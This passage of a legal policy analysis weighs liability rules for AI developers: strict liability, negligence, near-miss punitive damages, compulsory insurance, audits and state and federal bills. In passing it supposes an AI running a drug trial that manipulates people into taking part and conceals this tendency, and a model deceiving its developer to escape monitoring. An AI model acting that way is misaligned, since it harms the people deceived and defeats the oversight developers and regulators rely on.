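|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

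The last column adds the cost of the programme to the total expected harm. The company would choose the basic programme, because the advanced one costs $40 million more and reduces its expected loss by only $25 million. For society, that $40 million would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, and another $150 million for the comprehensive programme would prevent a further $800 million. All three programmes are worth their cost to society, and the comprehensive one is the best choice. Strict liability would also do little for victims, who could recover at most 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

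A richer company would take more precautions, choosing the advanced programme if it had more than $8 billion in assets and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion. The largest technology companies easily exceed the higher threshold, so the problem is worst for smaller developers. But an even larger disaster could justify precautions so expensive that the same problem would arise even for a very rich company.

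Strict liability also gives a company no reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. A company worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release.

Negligence can do better because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. The next table shows the company's total cost, assuming courts never make mistakes.

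| Safety programme | If courts require the advanced programme | If courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $200 million |

If courts require the advanced programme, the company avoids all liability by buying it, so it becomes the company's cheapest choice. A negligence rule then prevents $1 billion more in expected harm than strict liability does, for $40 million.

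Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures do not support this. Even if it takes no precautions, the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid damages. A court that applied the Learned Hand formula correctly would nevertheless require the comprehensive programme. The company would then find it cheaper to be negligent and would return to the basic programme, so in this example a court would get more safety by requiring less than the ideal amount.

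The benefit of negligence also depends on how well courts recognise care. If a company with the basic programme is certain to lose in court, the advanced one is worth buying only if it cuts the chance of losing below 40%. A rule that made developers prove their care could raise that chance above 40% again. Ramakrishnan says developers would keep some incentive under such a rule, because they would have a small but meaningful chance of persuading the jury. But on his own figures, the advanced programme is worth buying only if the company would then win more than 60% of the time, so a small chance isn't enough.

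### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe nobody could pay for. He would therefore penalise developers for the risk itself when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to deceive anyone. A more cunning system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. The victims would receive compensation, and Weil would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk of training or using such a system.

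The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, a penalty of $200 million for each near miss would account for the whole risk, and Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company could pay it. If there are only ten, each penalty would have to be $20 billion. Weil thinks that punitive damages would then be unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks, and that governments might have to approve models in advance, as they do drugs.

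Ten near misses per catastrophe might still be enough in Ramakrishnan's example. If every near miss bankrupted the company, and precautions prevented near misses as effectively as catastrophes, the company would face bankruptcy about eleven times as often as it would from catastrophes alone. The comprehensive programme would then be its cheapest choice.

US law is an obstacle to such large awards. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug-trial victims received $5 million, a nine-to-one ratio would allow roughly $45 million in punitive damages instead of $200 million. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, largely from the developer's own records. A penalty of that size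 would give the developer a strong reason not to keep those records.

### What insurance can repair

Compulsory insurance can make a company take account of losses larger than its assets. If Ramakrishnan's company had to insure against the full $200 billion, a premium that matched the risk would be $4 billion with no precautions and $200 million with the comprehensive programme. It would choose the comprehensive programme. Just over $32.5 billion of cover would be enough to lead it to that choice, because the company's own $5 billion would also be at stake.

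This works only if the insurer checks what the company does. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, they have less reason to be careful than they would without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can counter this by leaving part of the loss with the company, setting premiums individually, inspecting companies, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Insurers have sometimes spread good practices and funded safety research, but at other times they have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

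Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because market pressure already does more to prevent accidents that hurt customers. In Trout's view, requiring cover only for catastrophic risks would achieve more than a broad requirement to buy some insurance. Trout would prefer a specialised monopoly insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. A single developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout thinks such an insurer would probably not appear unless lawmakers required the cover.

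Trout also finds that insurance fits best with no-fault liability, or with a rule that makes one party exclusively liable. One likely reason is that insurers can then focus on predicting harm, without having to guess how juries will judge a developer's care. If so, strict liability is much stronger with compulsory insurance than without it.

Insurance also has limits. Five developers with $5 billion each could put at most $25 billion into a mutual insurer, so most of a $200 billion loss would need money from elsewhere. Weil says insurers will need better evaluations of models to decide what to cover and how much to charge. Ramakrishnan says a general-purpose model is hard to insure because people can misuse it in so many ways. The California Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) when it doubted that makers of sound parts could insure against the unknown dangers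 of every product that might contain those parts.

No payout could compensate for human extinction. Weil also accepts that liability won't make developers do enough safety research when most of the benefit goes to others, and suggests prizes and subsidies for that work. Victims also can't easily collect from a developer that keeps its assets abroad.

### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The closest of the current proposals to Weil's rule is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be liable, regardless of care, if its model caused any of these:

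- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Each frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Most businesses that only use the model or build it into their products would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to them.

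The hospitals' $40 million loss is far below the property threshold. The hospitals would have to show that the worm significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or that their loss was part of more than $1 billion of damage within a year.

The bill may cover everyday answers despite its thresholds, because it counts deaths together if they result from one developer's models over any 12 months, even if they have no common cause. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly contribute to 100 deaths in a year without any single disaster. The developer would then have to pay for them even if each answer had been reasonable, which would again give it a reason to refuse questions about medicines. A drafter who wants to cover only catastrophes should require a single event or a connected series of events. The drafter should also define "high-capability AI model", a term the bill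 uses in its open-weight rule and its exemptions but never defines.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies the bill partly on the grounds that victims lack access to the evidence, and the institute defends its product liability bill in a similar way. That is a better argument for requiring disclosure than for holding developers liable however careful they were. Weil's argument that even the best available care may be inadequate is a stronger one for strict liability. But the bill does not require insurance, so Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company could still choose the $10 million programme. Shared liability would help the victims only if a richer developer had contributed to the model.

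### Federal bills based mainly on fault

None of the main federal proposals goes as far.

| Proposal | What would make a developer liable | Would reasonable care protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophic harm caused by its model | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm caused by a defective AI product | Often, in disputes about design |
| Trump America AI Act, draft | Breach of a duty of care, or a defective product | It depends on the claim |
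| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Yes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal | Breach of a duty of care over catastrophic risks | Yes |

The AI LEAD Act's test of a feasible alternative design poses the same difficulty for victims that Weil finds in negligence, because if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, no such alternative exists. Ramakrishnan also notes that product liability generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would combine product claims with a duty of care, so its effect on a careful developer would depend on which claim the victim brought.

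Senator Josh Hawley has presented his proposal as strict liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, described him as pushing for strict developer liability. But the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October, bases liability on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. A company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage.

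The words "had reason to know" make it less useful for a developer to avoid testing. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, and the hospitals would have to show the same about the developer's safeguards in their suit.

The bill also includes criminal liability, and Murphy says the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. That threat still works when a company has no money left, so it could deter some shortcuts that damages cannot. It could also make executives much more nervous about written warnings from their own staff.

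Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty that would apply before anyone was hurt. In September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described it as a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable.

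A strong enough duty could solve the problem that neither liability rule solves in Ramakrishnan's example. The government could require the comprehensive programme before release, when the company could still afford it. But the negotiators also discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, which could displace a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill.

### Prospects in the next Congress

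Congress has not enacted any of these federal proposals. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes Hawley and Murphy's bill and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act among the measures likely to matter in the next Congress. Cruz said in November that he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

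Democrats will control Congress, but President Trump has said existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the main ideas for a bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The leading proposals it listed were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency. Strict liability was not among them, so a state legislature is more likely than Congress to try it first.

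## Protecting good safety practices within a liability rule

Under either strict liability or negligence, the security staff in the running case will still wonder whether to write up a bad test result. A legislature can add protections to either rule so that an honest report does the developer less damage in court. But a careless developer can use the same protections to avoid liability, so a drafter also needs to know how someone could abuse each one and how to detect it.

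### Repairs made after an injury

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured party cannot prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a precaution that a company took after the injury and that would have made the injury less likely. Without this rule, if a developer blocked the worm's method the day after the attack, the hospitals could use that fix to argue that it should have acted earlier, so its lawyers might prefer to wait. The hospitals can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the developer denies it.

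California has a similar rule for negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to strict product liability, because it thought a mass producer would repair a dangerous product even if the repair could be used as evidence against it. The difference could matter in the Raine case, where the family relies on OpenAI's fuller testing of GPT-5, a model released about four months after Adam's death. OpenAI could object to that evidence on a negligence claim, but probably not on a claim that GPT-4o was a defective product. Many courts also distinguish investigating an accident from repairing its cause, so a better test might not count as a repair. A legislature that wants developers to improve their tests should state that the rule covers those improvements.

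The rule does not protect the hospital test, because the test came before the worm. A developer could also exploit the rule by finishing a fix, withholding it because it slows the model, and releasing it after an attack as if in response. A dated version history would reveal this, and Rule 407 would probably not keep that history from the jury, since the developer wrote the fix before anyone was hurt.

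### A privilege for self-audits

A privilege would go further and let the developer withhold its candid internal reviews from plaintiffs altogether. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, DC, protected the minutes of meetings at which a hospital's staff reviewed a patient's death. The judge thought doctors would not criticise each other openly if lawyers could read what they said.

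Courts have mostly been reluctant to extend that idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the minutes of safety meetings held before the accident. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that such routine reviews are not privileged, partly because companies have good reasons to conduct them anyway. The hospital test is also a routine review before an accident, so the developer could not count on keeping its report secret.

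A legislature could create the privilege by statute, as several states did for environmental audits. The best template is probably the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects hospitals' analyses of medical errors but not patients' medical records. An AI version could protect the staff's discussion of why a safeguard failed, while leaving the test results, the logs and the decision to release the model open to discovery. The hospitals suing the developer could still prove that the model helped novices and that executives knew it, but they could not use an engineer's frank opinion that the team had rushed.

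A developer could abuse this protection by sending every damaging document through the protected channel. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital claimed the federal privilege for incident reports that it had placed in its patient safety system. The state's Supreme Court rejected the claim because Florida law required the hospital to keep those reports anyway. A judge can detect similar behaviour at an AI company by checking who received a document and when. If executives used it to decide whether to release a model, it was more than a self-audit. A developer that shows the jury a favourable audit should also have to hand over the unfavourable ones.

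Even a narrow privilege withholds valuable evidence when outsiders know so little about frontier models. For the test itself, it may be better to let the jury see the report when it decides on compensation, but bar punitive damages based on it if the developer gave the full result to a regulator before release. In the earlier record-keeping example, punitive damages cut the benefit of keeping records from $18 million to $2.8 million, so this limit would restore most of the incentive without reducing the hospitals' compensation. A developer might file a terrible result and release the model unchanged, hoping to avoid punitive damages. The statute should withdraw the protection in such cases, which the regulator could identify from its files.

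### Reports to a regulator

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests.

That protects the developer from journalists and rivals, but the Act preserves existing legal rights, so the hospitals could still seek the developer's own copy in discovery. One of the two recipients is also the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act. A similar arrangement made American pilots wary of reporting until NASA took over collecting the reports. A developer worried about these risks can comply by sending very little, because the Act requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies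 and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

Congress chose a stronger protection for reports of cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs cannot obtain or use the report that a company sends to the government, or documents it created solely to prepare that report, but they can still obtain all its other records. Under an equivalent AI law, the hospitals could get the logs and test results, but not the report in which the developer admitted what it did wrong. This is a good trade, since a developer that expected a jury to see the report would have written a much vaguer one.

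The law would also need to cover near misses. Most of the Illinois Act's critical incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical incident before anyone is hurt, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The bad hospital result would not count either. Developers could report such results through a voluntary channel with the same protection, and the regulator could warn rival developers without naming the source.

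A careless company could report early and vaguely to look cooperative, or claim that its whole investigation was preparation for the report. Regulators should compare what each company reports with what victims and outside researchers later find. The Illinois Act allows companies to amend their reports, and a company that regularly does so after newspaper stories is probably reporting only what it can no longer hide.

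### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would receive protection from tort liability for their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, which might raise antitrust problems if the developers did it themselves.

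The hospital worm is a case of customer misuse. A certified developer could therefore run the test and record the result without creating evidence for a suit like this one, but the hospitals would bear the $40 million loss.

This kind of reward is worth most to the companies that expect to pay the most in damages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer expects to pay $8 million in damages for misuse, a careless one expects to pay $32 million, and certification costs $10 million in fees and staff time. The careful developer wouldn't seek certification, because it would cost more than the damages. The careless one would spend up to another $22 million on improvements to qualify, so a strict certifier could make it do $20 million of safety work. But if a lenient certifier requires only $2 million of improvements, the careless developer gains $20 million and remains nearly as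 dangerous as before.

Ball's scheme includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. A government overseeing it should track which companies join first, which ones change certifiers after a bad review, and whether certified models cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones.

The reward can also be smaller. Under early versions of SB 813, California's 2026 law on independent audits, certification by a private body would have counted in a developer's favour in suits over personal injury and property damage. A drafter could adapt that idea by having certification create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The hospitals could then rebut it by proving, for example, that the developer had hidden the bad test result from its certifier.

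The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity for errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about its model and tell professionals about the model's known limitations. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill would protect developers that disclose known faults, and professionals, who remain responsible to their clients, could use the information to avoid relying on the model where it is weak.

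But a developer can disclose only the faults it knows about. The bill would require an update within 30 days of discovering a serious new way for the product to fail, so a developer that stops looking for failures would have few to report. A developer could also warn of every conceivable problem, so that no fault it left unfixed would count as undisclosed. Lists of limitations that hardly change from one model to the next would be a sign of both practices.

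### Illinois's SB 3444

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a much broader shield. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
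- It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

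OpenAI supported the bill, as Wired first reported in April. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the company told Wired that approaches like this would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework.

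There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability, because a developer that publishes its risk assessments gives future plaintiffs evidence, and one mistaken verdict after a catastrophe could bankrupt it. But neither reason justifies excusing careless developers along with careful ones.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That description overstates the bill's scope, since claims for smaller harms, including the hospitals' claim, would have survived. Oddly, though, a developer could have owed $40 million for carelessness that helped a human attacker, and nothing for the same carelessness if an AI agent did $2 billion of damage on its own.

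Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require intent or recklessness for liability in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

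The text supports Weil. The developer would have written its own protocol, which needed only a "high-level summary" of its testing and could say that it used no outside evaluators. As long as it followed this protocol, it would have owed nothing for negligence. Ramakrishnan's example company has $5 billion in assets and expects to lose $100 million if it takes no precautions against a $200 billion disaster. The shield would cut that expected loss to almost nothing, and the threat of damages would no longer justify even the $10 million safety programme.

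The recklessness condition would also have rewarded developers for knowing less about their models' risks, when a safe harbour for safety work should encourage them to find out more. A developer that tested thoroughly, found a danger it could only partly fix and released the model might have lost its protection because it knew of the risk. The chance of losing protection would have been much lower for a developer whose protocol promised only shallow tests.

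Several other provisions made the shield easier to get:

- A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated.
- Compliance with another state's substantially similar rules would have counted as compliance in Illinois. Developers might therefore have earned the shield by publishing what California already required.
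- Developers could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining what they had removed. SB 315, by contrast, makes them describe and justify redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Some abuse would have been visible, such as protocols growing shorter and vaguer, or a company telling courts that a model was not materially different after advertising it as a breakthrough. But the bill contained no penalty for a short or vague protocol. It also did not specify who had to prove recklessness or its absence, an omission that could have decided a case brought after a catastrophe.

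The bill never left committee. Senators extended its deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI had already backed away from the bill's liability protection. Niedermeyer wrote in testimony that month, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Transformer, *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). She said the company had supported the bill for other reasons.

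OpenAI and Anthropic then both backed SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. The bill requires more than SB 3444 would have and includes no liability shield. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urges other states to align on the elements that California, New York and Illinois share, including published risk assessments and incident reports. So developers' support for transparency rules does not seem to depend on immunity from catastrophic claims.

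### Making ignorance cost more than knowledge

A legislature can also protect testing by making it more expensive not to test. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers pay extra damages, which could go to the victim or the government, for incidents they did not discover and disclose. In a milder version, a developer would pay extra only if it had not taken reasonable measures to find and disclose the incident.

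The first version is easier to apply because the court only has to check whether the developer disclosed the incident. It suits cases where a rogue agent runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can see what happened. The second version is better suited to cases where a company has published its model's weights, because the first would be harsh on a company that cannot see what strangers do with them.

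He next proposes a similar surcharge for developers that had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look periodically for risks of the relevant kind. The less likely a developer is to lose a suit, the larger the surcharge must be. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $3 million and the developer sees a 5% chance of being held liable for a harm of that kind. The surcharge alone would justify the evaluation only if it exceeded $60 million. At a 1% chance, it would have to exceed $300 million, and after a rare catastrophe the company might be unable to pay even the ordinary damages.

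Ramakrishnan therefore also raises the possibility of making officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not used independent evaluators. They could not pay for the disaster either, but they could lose their own savings, and they could easily avoid that risk by hiring evaluators. This would protect them whatever the evaluators found, so unlike a general threat of personal liability, the rule would not make them afraid of written warnings.

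His last suggestion would penalise a developer for not using a concrete precaution that a comparable company already used, if the precaution might well have prevented the catastrophe. A developer with a better safeguard would then have a reason to publicise it, to put pressure on its rivals. But the developers might all prefer that none of them be the first to adopt a new safeguard. The Justice Department suspected the carmakers of a similar preference in 1969.

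The easiest way for a developer to avoid these penalties is to have a friendly evaluator carry out a token investigation and show them very little. A regulator could suspect this if outsiders kept finding incidents that the developer had missed, or if an evaluator had reviewed many models without making a serious criticism.

Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such measures can fully counteract the incentives that liability creates. He also describes a danger that surcharges could make worse. A developer that has caused ruinous harm may have years before judgment. If it expects to go bankrupt anyway, it has little to lose by racing ahead with something riskier that might earn enough to save it. This is one reason he wants outsiders to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

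### Audits that the developer does not control

SB 315 gives outsiders some of that power. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

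Such a report would give the hospitals an auditor's account of the developer's conduct, written before the attack. A developer gains less from keeping poor records if an auditor will note what is missing. The report also gives a careful developer independent evidence of its care, which a jury is likely to trust more than the developer's own files.

However, the audit has a large gap. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that never promised to run the hospital test could therefore skip it and still pass. The Act requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, so anyone could see specific promises disappearing from one version to the next. But a list of minimum tests, set by a public body and updated often, would be a better safeguard.

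The trade association NetChoice raised a more basic objection in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, so companies would face penalties for failing to do the impossible. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports part of this. Of its four levels of assurance, the first matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. But the lower levels are enough to check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, which requires no new science.

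The proposal would let auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. It also includes a body to supervise auditors, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI. Audit findings would expire automatically once the facts behind them changed, since a model update can make a conclusion misleading within days. An annual audit like the one Illinois requires could easily miss the model that the attacker used.

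Illinois also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and bar auditors from copying or removing documents. This protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it could leave an auditor with little to show a court three years later. A drafter could require the auditor to seal a copy of the key evidence and leave it at the developer's premises, where only a judge could open it. If the seal was broken or the copy was missing, the court could presume that the contents were unfavourable to the developer.

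### Which device suits which practice

| Safety practice | Device that best protects it | Limit on the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for new dangers | Extra damages for not investigating, and no punitive damages based on results sent to a regulator before release | Lost if the developer ignores the result |
| Writing frank internal reviews | A narrow privilege for opinions and analysis | Test results, logs and release decisions stay open to plaintiffs |
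| Keeping test records and logs | Outside audits, with sealed copies of key evidence | Auditors check minimum tests as well as the developer's own promises |
| Hiring outside evaluators | Penalties for not hiring them | Evaluators must be independent and have real access |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Reports that plaintiffs cannot use in court | The underlying records remain available |
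| Monitoring use and securing weights | Certification that creates a rebuttable presumption of care | Lost if the developer misled the certifier |
| Fixing a model after an injury | The rule on later repairs, extended to better tests | Does not cover fixes held back before the injury |
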